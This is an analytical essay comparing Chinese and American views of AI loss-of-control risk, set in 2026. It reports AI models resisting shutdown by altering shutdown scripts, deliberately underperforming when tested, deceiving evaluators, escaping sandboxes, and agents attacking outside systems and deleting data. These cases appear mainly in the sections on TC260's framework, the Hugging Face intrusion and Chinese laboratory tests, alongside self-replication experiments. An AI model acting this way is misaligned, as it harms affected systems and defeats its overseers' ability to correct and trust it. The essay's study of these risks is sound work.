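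Even some critics assume that Amodei is sincere. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, compares his views on China to religious dogma, held on faith and without interest in contrary evidence, which implies that he believes them. But a chip ban does the same harm to China whatever the motive behind it, so Chinese officials could believe everything in Amodei's essay and still oppose the policy.

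### Liu Shengyu and the power of private companies

Chen worries about countries monopolising AI, while Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who published his blog post on the same day as Chen's essay, worries about companies doing so. In the passages Zhang translates for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Liu imagines two extreme futures. One is communism, in which AI raises everyone's standard of living, though he breaks off there for fear of the censors. The other, which he dreads, is the world of *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game set in a city controlled by giant corporations.

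Liu writes that Anthropic permanently controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, but thinks Liu probably saw it as a fair reply to Amodei's accusations against China. Liu says he stays at DeepSeek because it publishes its models and offers them cheaply, which might make a future dominated by corporations a little less likely.

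Comments on Liu's blog and on the Chinese sites Zhihu and Xiaohongshu were overwhelmingly supportive, and some called Anthropic "techno-fascist". State-owned Yicai and other prominent outlets covered the post sympathetically. DeepSeek neither endorsed it nor asked Liu to remove it. Online comments are a poor sample of what Chinese researchers think, particularly on censored platforms. Zhang finds the reaction worrying because it comes from the Chinese people who have the closest contact with American AI researchers, and they are starting to conclude that only hostility to China motivates the Americans.

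She attributes this to each side misjudging how the other thinks. Analysts in Beijing search balance sheets and opinion polls for the interests behind American statements, and often miss real conviction. At a summer conference in Seoul, Zhang told a Chinese man with years of experience around AI that Amodei simply believes democracies must dominate such a powerful technology. The man was baffled that this was the whole explanation.

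Liu's fear is not unique to China. The American investor Chamath Palihapitiya also accused Amodei of trying to stop open source and concentrate enormous power in Anthropic, and Global Times repeated his remark. A Chinese company with a permanent lead could keep the best AI for a minority just as easily as an American one, and so could the Party. Liu's argument depends on DeepSeek continuing to publish its best models after it no longer needs to.

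### Open models as the remedy

China's answer to monopoly is an open ecosystem, the opposite of the "closed-source ecosystems" on Chen's list. In this ecosystem, developers publish their models, poorer countries use and adapt them, and governments write the rules together. ChinaTechNews (2026), summarising Global Times, presents this as China's alternative to Amodei's restrictions.

Xi called for a "consensus-based" framework at the BRICS summit on 13 September. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American research institute that works on AI takeover, quotes him using the same phrase in Shanghai in July, so his call was not a reply to Amodei's essay of 12 September. Consensus would suit China because a rule that needs everyone's agreement can't lock in an American lead. It would also let any country, including China, block a safety rule it disliked.

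Openness serves Chinese interests in other ways. In *China's AI Strategy*, the political economist Di Dongsheng urges China to use open-source technology and low prices to compete for influence in third countries, which he thinks may decide the contest between Chinese and American AI. A company that is behind also gives up less by publishing its model than a leader would. These incentives are a reason to doubt that China would stay open if it took the lead, though they don't make the models any less useful to the people who download them.

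Open-weight models weaken a monopoly. An Indian hospital that relied on Fable 5 in June lost access when Washington intervened, while a hospital running a downloaded model on its own machines would have been unaffected. Free models also limit what closed developers can charge. But the second hospital still needs chips, and it depends on a foreign company for the next version. Open weights also do not remove the export controls, which are Chen's main complaint.

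The drawback is that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Users can also strip out its safeguards, and even The Daily Wire says this concern "has merit" in an article attacking Anthropic's position on open models. If a developer discovers after release that its model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, it can publish a safer version, but the dangerous one stays on thousands of computers. The same is true of a model that turns out to deceive its users. To escape its developer, an AI system would first have to copy its own weights to other machines, but an open-weight model's developer has already distributed them.

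Publishing the weights of models well behind the frontier is probably worth the risk, because researchers have had months to study similar closed models and defenders have had time to prepare. The case for publishing gets weaker as open models approach the frontier, where nobody yet knows what a new model can do. But Chen and Liu fear a monopoly on those models most. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 worldwide in June because it had never published the weights. That control let one government cut off every foreign user, but a developer would also need it if a model turned out to be dangerous.

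## Loss of control in Chinese policy and science

On 14 September, the day Guo warned foreign journalists against "fearmongering", the Chinese standards committee TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). In the preface, the committee writes that AI is already "self-accelerating", because models have begun to optimise their own learning and improve themselves recursively. It wants people to watch whether the speed and direction of this progress go beyond what they can foresee and control. Amodei gave the same process as his first reason for slowing down, but TC260 doesn't ask anyone to slow down and calls AI innovation the first priority.

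Chinese officials clearly consider the possibility that AI escapes control. It is harder to tell whether their documents affect what Chinese developers do.

### Three versions of the Framework

TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, prepared version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Research institutes, companies and one of the regulator's technical centres helped, according to the official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The committee has published a version every September since 2024, so a third was due regardless of Amodei's essay.

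In an early October column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) takes the English translation as a sign that the committee wanted to reach Western readers. It probably did, but version 2.0 also came in both languages, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* noted for European companies that follow Chinese standards. The warnings are in the Chinese text too, so TC260 did not write them only for foreigners.

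The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how the first two versions word the danger. The third goes well beyond them:

| Version | What the committee fears | Where the fear appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2024) | Future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control | Near the end of the list of risks, under ethics |
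| 2.0 (September 2025) | AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence and then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power | Also among the governing principles, as "trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
| 3.0 (September 2026) | Models and agents break rules, take permissions, deceive evaluators and attack outside systems; self-improving AI may outrun human control | In the preface, the principles and the sections on models and cyberattacks |

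An expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained that the principle added in 2025 was meant to guard against losses of control that threaten human survival and development, including "AI breaking loose". This describes takeover risk without using the term.

The 2024 scenario reads like science fiction, and self-awareness is a poor target for regulation because nobody knows how to test for it. By 2026 TC260 could describe behaviour that testers had seen. Some models refused to shut down when told to, and altered or disabled the shutdown script to continue their task. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of an isolated environment to improve their test score and entered real systems outside. TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports without naming a company, but the last closely resembles the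 Hugging Face intrusion.

The committee concludes that such behaviour could defeat safety limits, let models avoid human intervention, and make safety tests less reliable. The American account of takeover includes the same step.

TC260 also describes an agent that starts with a legitimate task, decides on its own to attack another system and carries out the attack. The committee writes that, in a serious case, this could cause a large cybersecurity incident without warning. Amodei's global botnet would be such an incident, though unlike the committee, he gives a date and a damage estimate.

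### What "loss of control" means in Chinese

Chinese authors use one word, *shikong*, for several kinds of failure. In 2025, a Tsinghua University glossary of AI risk terms found no established definition of the word in Chinese writing about AI. According to the glossary, it can mean either that a thing stops working according to its rules or its users' wishes, or that people lose the ability to operate and manage it. A robot arm that swings wildly until a worker cuts the power is out of control only in the first sense, because someone can still stop it.

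This ambiguity makes it easy to overestimate how much China and the American labs agree. The Chinese guidelines on agents from May 2026 list "operational loss of control" with data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and software flaws, so the phrase there seems to mean a product malfunction. Counting how often *shikong* appears in Chinese documents would therefore prove very little. But an AI that competes with humans for control can only fit the second meaning, and version 1.0 described an AI takeover two years before Amodei's essay.

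### How high the danger ranks

TC260 sorts AI risks into three classes: defects in the technology, dangers from its use, and secondary effects on society. It lists AI escaping human control in the third class, after changes to social structure, the environment, culture and ethics. The first class includes four risks from models, starting with hallucination (false output that a model makes up) and ending with disobedience.

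As with Chen's list, the order doesn't prove much. The committee grades severity separately, by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. A chatbot that invents a film review and an agent that controls a power station would get very different grades even if both hallucinated.

Some of the classification is political. TC260 lists foreign export controls among the "inherent" safety risks of AI because a supplier's government can cut off chips and software. This puts Chen's complaint about monopoly into a technical document. An American engineer would hardly call a trade restriction an inherent defect of a model, though suddenly being unable to replace chips is a real problem for a developer.

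Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern in version 2.0 about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, while the Party kept its "unwavering focus" on political content. They call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body.

The newsletter AI Safety in China reports the clearest ranking, in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The think tank gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Thorbecke's September column would have been stronger if it had cited this source instead of Chen's essay. But the think tank made its judgement before the Hugging Face intrusion, and it should change the ranking if the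 evidence about likelihood changes.

CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Nothing in the Framework contradicts this view. Hubinger was far less confident when replying to Coxon.

### Whether the Framework binds developers

The Framework is guidance, and a developer does not break the law merely by departing from it. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster CCTV that although it isn't mandatory, regulators can use it as a "ruler" to measure companies. He thinks companies also gain customers' trust by following it. Both incentives are real, especially because Chinese regulators can keep a product off the market.

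The Cyberspace Administration may prefer guidance to legislation. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the regulator keeps its influence over AI policy through yearly updates by the standards committee TC260. The committee can revise its guidance every autumn, while legislators took eight years to make the first major revision of the Cybersecurity Law. That speed is useful when models change this quickly, but the guidance isn't legally binding.

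Version 3.0 offers several measures against loss of control:

- Regulators and developers should build systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.
- Officials should match safeguards to the grade of risk and let companies try new products under supervision, with some room for mistakes.
- Developers, service providers and users each have their own safety duties, and a separate appendix deals with managing the risks of agents.
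- Researchers and governments should work out common rules for catastrophic AI risks.

Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the text, explained the testing system in 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators make spot checks. As described, this resembles the outside evaluation Amodei wants. The main difference, according to Reuters, is that China's standards let developers commission outside assessments, but nobody has proposed placing independent monitors permanently inside the companies. Assessors who come only at a developer's request will see less than monitors who are there every day.

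In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's technical centre, said China urgently needs routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of safety guardrails. Such tests are presumably not yet common.

China has binding rules for AI services, but they were not written to address AI takeover. By 30 June 2026, companies had filed 988 generative AI services and registered another 598 applications or functions, according to *China Cyberspace*. Registration doesn't cover models that a company uses only in its own laboratory, even though such models can cause harm outside it, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal exercise.

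### Xi on technology going out of control

Xi has talked about keeping AI under control for years. In October 2018 he told the Politburo, the Party's top officials, to ensure that AI was "safe, reliable and controllable". The phrase predates the current American debate, since he used it four years before ChatGPT.

Xi gave the Politburo a more specific instruction shortly before he visited a Beijing technology park in February 2026. He asked officials to prepare for technology going out of control, ethical failures and the misuse of data. *智启新潮护安澜* (2026), a long review of cybersecurity policy from the magazine *China Cyberspace*, quotes the passage. Xi was referring to new technologies in general, but the magazine and TC260 both apply his words to AI. TC260's principle on preventing loss of control includes the technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response that Xi demanded, and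 adds laws.

This is how a remark by Xi turns into work for officials, so similar wording in many Chinese documents should count as little more than one piece of evidence. If five agencies repeat Xi's phrase, they may have taken it from his speeches without examining the danger independently.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi asked four questions:

1. How should people get along with machines that begin to think?
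2. How can they ensure safety when algorithms take part in decisions?
3. How can governance keep up when technology challenges ethics?
4. How can everyone benefit when the gap keeps widening?

TC260 presents version 3.0 as part of the search for answers to a set of questions. The first two concern control but don't mention catastrophe, and the fourth concerns access. In the same speech in which he said that AI must stay under human control, Xi told the authorities to pay attention both to risks within the technology and to risks from its use. The headline of a Swiss report by Lercher (2026), *Chinas Staatschef Xi fordert Kontrolle und Offenheit bei KI-Wettstreit mit den USA*, reflects this balance by pairing control with openness.

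The phrase "human control" doesn't specify which humans, so it can be supported both by a Party that wants to control what chatbots tell citizens and by a scientist who fears a robot rebellion. Thorbecke notes that Xi repeated the demand for human control to Trump and has his own interest in keeping order. That interest doesn't make the demand insincere, because a government that insists on controlling its citizens would have strong reasons to fear an AI it couldn't control.

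### Two readings of the Hugging Face intrusion

The July intrusion gave Chinese officials a real case to discuss. *China Cyberspace* reports that agents broke into Hugging Face, which turned to American closed models for help, but the models' rigid safety mechanisms made them refuse. It credits the open model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.AI), with resolving the crisis, and says OpenAI later admitted that its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had gone out of control.

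The magazine presents the intrusion and a second American case from August as evidence of dangers that AI development must face. In the second case, OpenAI slowed part of its work on a model called Astra because internal tests suggested that the model might reach the company's "critical" safety threshold. The article does not call OpenAI's caution fearmongering, although a Chinese reader would almost certainly notice that both cases happened in the United States.

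The story also promotes Chinese open models, and the magazine claims more for them than Hugging Face did. According to Reuters, Hugging Face said it found American models less useful than GLM-5.2 for investigating the intrusion, which is different from ending it. In both accounts, OpenAI's agents were responsible and the Chinese model helped, but the accounts differ on how much it helped and how completely the American models failed.

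The two lessons are also in tension. The first supports tighter limits on what models can do, while the second is that limits hindered the rescue. Both can be right if developers restrict agents' access to other computers and let trusted defenders ask sensitive questions. *China Cyberspace* doesn't try to reconcile them, and its publisher itself requires Chinese chatbots to refuse many questions.

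Chinese state television focused on the first lesson. On 27 September CCTV's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026) ("How can countries hold the line together when AI oversteps?") followed a briefing by the UN's independent scientific panel on AI. According to the briefing, the agents had set up communication between environments meant to be separate. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said experts used to discuss such risks through scenarios and now have real cases to investigate.

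The experts on the programme explained the agents' behaviour much as American alignment researchers would. Liu Dian of Fudan University said an agent can break a goal into steps that its users never expected. Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University, said models learn unethical ways of solving problems from the internet, and that developers had not adequately taught them which to avoid. He stressed that the agents had no wish to hurt anyone but used unacceptable means, and called this "the real risk of AI". Amodei describes the swarm's devotion more dramatically, but he and Zeng both think an ordinary goal is enough to cause this behaviour.

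CCTV also covered an Australian case, in which one of OpenAI's agents entered a government health-insurance statistics portal without permission in June and opened files that weren't public. OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September, by email to a public inbox. Liu said attacks on public services would be more dangerous because those services hold citizens' data and run things such as traffic lights. He presented this as a possibility and didn't predict an imminent disaster.

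### What Chinese scientists fear

A month later, agents were among the main subjects at China's national computing conference. Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua, said that one of his students had told an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for risky tests. The agent instead tried it on the student's work computer and deleted all the data. China Youth Daily's *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (2026) presents this as proof that agents can break through isolation. But the agent may already have had access to the computer and ignored the instruction, in which case it did not break through anything.

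Wei Tao, the chief technology security officer of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, said his team never worries about how evil an agent is. He finds agents clever but childish and very easy to mislead. Attackers can plant instructions in the documents, databases and tools that an agent uses. He thinks a deeper problem is that people direct agents in ordinary language, which is too ambiguous to set precise limits. This is closer to Chen's fear of hijacked agents than to Coxon's fear of systems that seize power. But an agent that misunderstands the limits of its authority can do damage even if nobody attacks it and it isn't seeking power.

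Xiao Yajun, who works on cybersecurity at Huawei, told the conference that agents could form "super-complex systems" of an unprecedented kind, and that keeping them within set limits was now the greatest challenge. One speaker proposed four rules:

- AI may plan for itself, but may not rewrite its ultimate goals.
- AI may improve itself, but may not approve its own evolution.
- AI may use resources, but may not acquire more on its own.
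- AI may use tools, but may not extend its own permissions.

These rules would block most of the steps by which American researchers expect a takeover to happen. The second rule permits recursive self-improvement as long as people approve each advance. But the rules may be hard to enforce, because an agent that deceives its evaluators could get approval for changes they don't understand.

Some Chinese writing deals directly with catastrophe. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, Weng Chunlu (2025) uses Chernobyl as a metaphor for the AI accident that safety rules should prevent. Weng recommends planning for the worst case, fixing safety thresholds and building in redundancy so that one failure doesn't bring down the whole system. He was a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. His paper shows that a researcher there can take an AI disaster seriously in print, though it isn't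 Party policy. In June 2026 a team at Fudan also prepared a report for the Shanghai conference, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, 2026), so artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hardly a taboo subject either.

### What Chinese laboratories have tested

Chinese researchers have also run experiments on loss of control. In December 2024, Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University tested whether AI systems could copy themselves, a step that TC260 had named three months earlier. They gave two open-weight models the software tools to operate a computer and told them to make working copies of themselves. In ten trials each, Meta's Llama model succeeded five times and Alibaba's Qwen model nine times. In March 2025, the team reported success with 11 of 32 systems, including some small enough to run on a personal computer.

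The researchers had told the models to replicate, so the experiment tested their ability to do so and provides little evidence about whether a model would try to escape without being told to. Copying an open-weight model is also much easier than stealing a closed model's weights from a guarded server. But a developer that wants to stop runaway copies needs to know which models can make them, and in 2025 some quite modest models already could.

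In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing risks from frontier AI. The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. Four of the seven concern loss of control. The framework sets a yellow line and a red line for each danger. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release. If it crosses the red line, its developer should suspend development or release.

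No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models stayed below the yellow line for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, crossed it. Most models crossed it for manipulation. These results are dated, since models in 2026 can do far more. The design has held up better because it specifies in advance which results should make a developer stop. The safety policies of American frontier companies are similar, but a research institute's red line doesn't bind Alibaba or DeepSeek.

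Tests of misuse have found weaker protection. The think tank that gave AGI a medium-to-low priority also evaluated coding models, and AI Safety in China reports that most of them lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. In January 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, wrote that defences for AI were still at an exploratory stage and that safety testing was becoming harder. Neither institution had an obvious reason to understate the safety of Chinese AI, so their findings deserve some trust.

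### What the companies do

In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, DeepSeek among them, signed voluntary safety commitments that included testing their models for dangerous behaviour. Hu Xia of Shanghai AI Laboratory compares technical protection to a seat belt, which works only if the user also takes safety seriously. The commitments have the same weakness, since they depend on each company to keep them while it competes with hundreds of others. Thorbecke puts the number of large language models in China at nearly 1,000.

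In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its sandbox during a cybersecurity evaluation. Reuters says the sandbox belonged to Britain's AI Security Institute, while Thorbecke credits the finding to Frontier Security, an American company that may have been using the institute's test environment. In either case, people outside China made the escape public. The incident was much less serious than the Hugging Face intrusion, but it shows that disobedient agents are not only an American problem.

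Some Chinese developers acknowledge the risk of losing control of AI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, co-authored a recent paper warning that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy". Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that worries American companies. He suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel that risk too, though he acknowledged the need for balance.

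Xu may also be underestimating Chinese AI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thorbecke cites, argues that many Westerners underestimate China's progress in recursive self-improvement, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. If so, the process described in TC260's preface may already be under way in laboratories whose work few outsiders can see.

Chinese practice falls furthest short of Chinese policy here. TC260 has described models that deceive their evaluators, and an official at a regulator has asked for routine tests, but the published evidence about Chinese companies comes mostly from institutes and foreigners. American openness is limited too. Australia did not hear until September about an intrusion in June. China's procedure for reporting cybersecurity incidents would help if an escaped agent damaged someone's network, but a model that only cheats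 on a private test damages no network, so its developer could fix the test without telling anyone.

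## Why the emphasis differs

Chinese officials know that AI could escape human control, but they say less about it than Anthropic does. Observers mostly suggest four reasons: Beijing trusts its power to shut a dangerous system down, Chinese culture has less fear of machines, Chinese companies are too far behind to worry yet, or people in China say what suits their careers and the censors. Several of these could be true together, but they lead to different predictions. If Chinese developers are calm because they trail the Americans, they should get more nervous as they catch up, but if their calm comes from cultural influences such as Daoism, it should last.

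### Pulling the plug

In the New York Times on 27 September 2026, Lily Kuo described a belief that Beijing could shut down a dangerous AI and arrest those responsible. China does have unusual means of doing so. State-owned companies run the electricity grid and the main telecoms networks, and the Party has stopped very powerful companies before. In November 2020 regulators halted Ant Group's stock market listing, then the largest ever planned, two days before trading was to begin.

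Such confidence would explain part of Chen's list. Chinese police can arrest an engineer in Hangzhou but not a propagandist in Virginia, so a minister who trusts them will worry more about the propagandist. This confidence explains the contrast with the United States less well, because Washington can get models switched off too. In June a single order about foreign users led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, but that hasn't reassured the Anthropic researchers who fear an AI takeover.

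A shutdown works only if somebody notices the problem in time. Models that deceive their evaluators, like those TC260 describes, could hide the first signs of trouble. Whoever notices must then report it. The threat of arrest gives developers a good reason to be careful beforehand, but it may do harm once an agent has escaped, because it gives the engineer a reason to keep quiet. Chinese authorities have also suppressed early warnings. In the first weeks of Covid-19, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor for telling colleagues about the new disease.

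Officials would also need to know which machines to turn off, and they won't learn about every model inside a laboratory through registration. Cutting the power to a data centre stops everything else that runs there, and if a hospital or a bank depends on it, somebody will argue for delaying the shutdown.

Copies are the hardest part, because nobody can recall open weights. AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside*, a discussion of Chinese AI, says there is "no API left to revoke" for published AI models that design biological molecules. (An API lets customers use a model that runs on the developer's computers.) Beijing can close the company behind an open-weight chatbot, but a copy in São Paulo will keep running and, as the Fudan experiments suggest, might be able to copy itself.

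In 2021 China tried to shut down one kind of computing nationwide when it banned Bitcoin mining, in which computers do calculations to earn the currency. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from nearly half in the spring to zero in July, then recovered to about a fifth by September. Many miners had moved their machines abroad, and others apparently carried on in secret. Beijing was able to shut down much of a large industry within weeks, but it still missed a good deal. The mining that continued did little damage, whereas one surviving copy of a dangerous AI system might be enough to renew the threat. Miners were probably also easier to find than such a copy would be, because their machines use enormous amounts of electricity.

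Even if China could reliably shut down its own AI systems, that would not protect it from an American system loose on the internet. Anyone in Beijing who trusts in China's ability to do so and takes the American warnings seriously should therefore be very worried about American AI. But Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, describes a calmer reaction. He reports that the Chinese authorities tell the United States it is welcome to restrain its own dangerous AI, but don't intend to slow down themselves. That reaction makes more sense if they doubt such dangerous AI will come soon.

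The belief that AI can be unplugged if it becomes dangerous is probably sincere, and it fits the common view among Chinese policymakers that AI is powerful but governable. But Xi has told officials to prepare early warning and emergency response systems, which would be largely unnecessary if they could rely on shutting AI off.

### Daoism, Buddhism and films about robots

A second explanation is that Chinese traditions treat AI as part of nature, so a thinking machine seems less alien. Big Think quotes Bing Song, director of the Berggruen Institute's China Center, who writes that Daoist and Buddhist thought is full of "other intelligent beings", most of them more powerful and longer-lived than humans. A person who grew up with such ideas might regard superintelligence as another of these beings. Some Buddhists also hold that even things without feeling have Buddha nature, so an artificial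 mind could have it too.

Big Think objects that the early followers of these schools often criticized machines. In a story from the *Zhuangzi*, one of the founding texts of Daoism, an old gardener refuses to use a device for lifting water because, he says, people who use machines acquire machine-like hearts. Two thousand years of philosophy include quotations that support either side, so the texts alone won't settle much.

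Not all living Chinese philosophers sound relaxed about AI either. Bertrand (2026), in *What's left for us after AI?*, argues that Western thinkers experience AI as a rival because they put intelligence at the centre of what makes us human, which Chinese tradition never did. But one of his main examples is Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who thinks that making AI share human values "may very well be a suicidal mistake". Zhao disagrees with American alignment researchers about the remedy, but he seems no less afraid than they are.

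Other authors explain the difference partly through films. openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* contrasts *The Terminator* with Chinese blockbusters such as *The Wandering Earth*, which celebrate science and huge engineering projects. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces American fears of AI to films made after the atomic bombs of 1945 and to a loss of faith that democratic societies can manage themselves.

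The films are poor evidence. CSIS's list includes *Godzilla*, which is Japanese. China also has its own popular story about a rogue AI. In *The Wandering Earth* (2019), a space station's computer gives up on saving the planet and overrides its human crew. Jordan Schneider, who edits the newsletter ChinaTalk, thinks science fiction made American developers more enthusiastic about AI. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), he says they read utopian novels by writers such as Iain M. Banks when they were young and believe they are building that future.

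A better test is to compare countries. If Daoism and Buddhism cause the optimism, countries without them should be more nervous. In its 2026 survey of 32 countries, the polling company Ipsos found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. But Latin America has very few Daoists, and mostly Muslim Indonesia came just behind China in an earlier Ipsos survey. It would also help to compare mainland China with Taiwan and Singapore, which share much of the tradition but have different governments.

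Recent experience fits the pattern better. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* describes the Pearl River Delta, the manufacturing region next to Hong Kong, where economic output grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001 and new technology arrived as part of a better life. Someone who got their first computer when they first earned a decent salary has good reason to like computers, while an American factory worker of the same age may associate automation with losing their income.

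Experience can also change attitudes quickly, and it seems to be doing so in China. In July 2026 a Semafor columnist reported that AI was the first new technology in living memory that people there had met with apprehension instead of unrestrained enthusiasm. Ancient philosophy can hardly explain this change, since people were cheerful about smartphones only a few years earlier.

Culture explains officials' views even less well than the public's. Chen lists six dangers of AI and quotes Xi rather than the *Zhuangzi*. If an inherited tradition does shape officials' views, it is probably a modern one. Semafor notes that the Party grew out of an early twentieth-century movement of students and intellectuals who wanted "Mr. Science" to cure China's weakness. Many of them blamed that weakness on the old traditions.

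Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, gives a less sweeping explanation in his interview with Thompson. He says Americans have always judged AI by whether it brings AGI closer, so they treat every incident as evidence on that question. China's leaders see AI as a way to improve many industries and haven't spent years viewing it in terms of AGI. This could explain why the Hugging Face intrusion alarmed Hubinger more than it alarmed Chen, even if the two countries feel the same way about machines.

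Even so, the two countries' AI communities may differ fairly little. *Chinese AI*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast with Brian Tse of Concordia AI, presents them as similar, with ambitious start-ups, much the same methods, and institutes that study AI's dangers.

### Being behind

Chinese companies' position in the AI race may better explain how developers behave. Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* ("China has no time for AI panic"), reports that China's leading AI companies want to overtake the United States whatever it takes. In China, she writes, the fear of losing control is seen as a purely American problem, and developers dismiss the American panic as hypocrisy.

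Some of those developers know they are far behind. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*, Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the odds of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. At the same Beijing conference, Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the gap might be widening. American computing infrastructure was 10 to 100 times larger. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) reported in June that DeepSeek still hoped to at least double the size of every department in pursuit of AGI, while researchers warned that such fierce rivalry could have drawbacks.

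A developer that is behind has some reason to fear its own models less. If dangerous abilities appear first in the most capable models, developers further behind will get a warning. Rapley thinks this applies to recursive self-improvement, which doesn't appear imminent in China. Followers may also be able to copy the leader's solutions. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as "fast followers" who can leave the hard work on alignment and security to the Americans and then build on it.

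That plan has an obvious weakness, since by Hubinger's account the Americans do not yet have a solution to copy. Even a method that works may not transfer easily to a model trained differently, and the leader may keep the details secret. Chinese laboratories would also have little warning, because if their models are several months behind, whatever goes wrong in an American laboratory in January could go wrong in a Chinese one before the end of the year.

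The risk a model poses depends on how developers use it as well as how capable it is. Thorbecke observes that the Chinese industry has put significantly more resources into agents. A mediocre agent with access to thousands of company networks could do more harm than a much more capable one isolated in a laboratory, and Kimi K3 got through a sandbox even though its developer was supposedly behind. A company rushing to catch up will probably also spend less time on testing, so being behind may make its models more dangerous at any given level of ability.

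The two countries' different strengths may also affect which dangers their researchers imagine. Zilan Qian, whose essay Thompson quotes, writes that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to develop through robots and feedback from the physical world, while Americans expect it to arrive suddenly through software that improves itself. China has many robot manufacturers and few advanced chips, and the United States has the reverse. The Chinese scenario would leave more time to notice a problem, because robots take months to build, whereas software can be copied in seconds. Qian thinks each side imagines the future it is best equipped to build, which makes it hard for either to recognise what the other is doing.

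If this explanation is right, Chinese developers will worry more as their models improve. The three versions of the Framework offer some support for this, since they became much more specific about rogue behaviour between 2024 and 2026. But TC260 was already warning in 2024 about AI that seeks power, so being behind didn't stop officials from thinking about it. The explanation accounts better for why companies don't slow down than for what officials believe.

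This explanation may not hold for the companies much longer either. Thompson reports signs in China of the ambitions that frighten Coxon. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors at a closed meeting in May that he was committed to building AGI. Thompson also reports that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on AI that could direct its own improvement without people.

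### What people can say

All these explanations assume that public statements show what people in China think. Kretschmer (2026) doubts this in *China und künstliche Intelligenz*, calling China's attempt to present itself as the alternative to the American tech industry a show that nobody should believe.

Chinese censors don't ban talk of AI catastrophe. On 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay, the state news site Guangming Online carried a Global Times report, translated by Cowhig, under a headline about an American researcher's "doomsday warning". According to the report, three Anthropic researchers feared that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. State media also print the opposite view. In January a commentary in China Daily (2026) dismissed "AI doomers", arguing that a chatbot which misleads people is "merely doing what it was programmed to do". That misunderstands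 how these models are made, because developers don't write out a chatbot's behaviour in advance.

Liu Shengyu worried about the censors when he mentioned communism, but he wrote quite freely about an arms race in which everyone seems set on "destroying themselves". A Chinese researcher can probably warn that AI will escape from its developers, but it would be far riskier to write that the Party couldn't stop it, or that a company the leadership favours is being reckless.

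This makes the published evidence lopsided. Chinese magazines and television cover accidents at OpenAI extensively, while the news about Kimi K3 came from outside China. Some Chinese readers have presumably concluded from this coverage that rogue agents are mainly an American problem.

Careers and money also affect how people talk about AI risk, even where censorship doesn't. Beijing wants AI throughout the economy, so an official gains more by opening a data centre than by questioning whether anyone needs it. Taipei Times (2025) describes data centres that are sitting unused across China because local governments raced to please Beijing. An executive would also take a risk by telling investors that the company's product might kill people, though Anthropic gave roughly that warning in its share prospectus and still raised the money.

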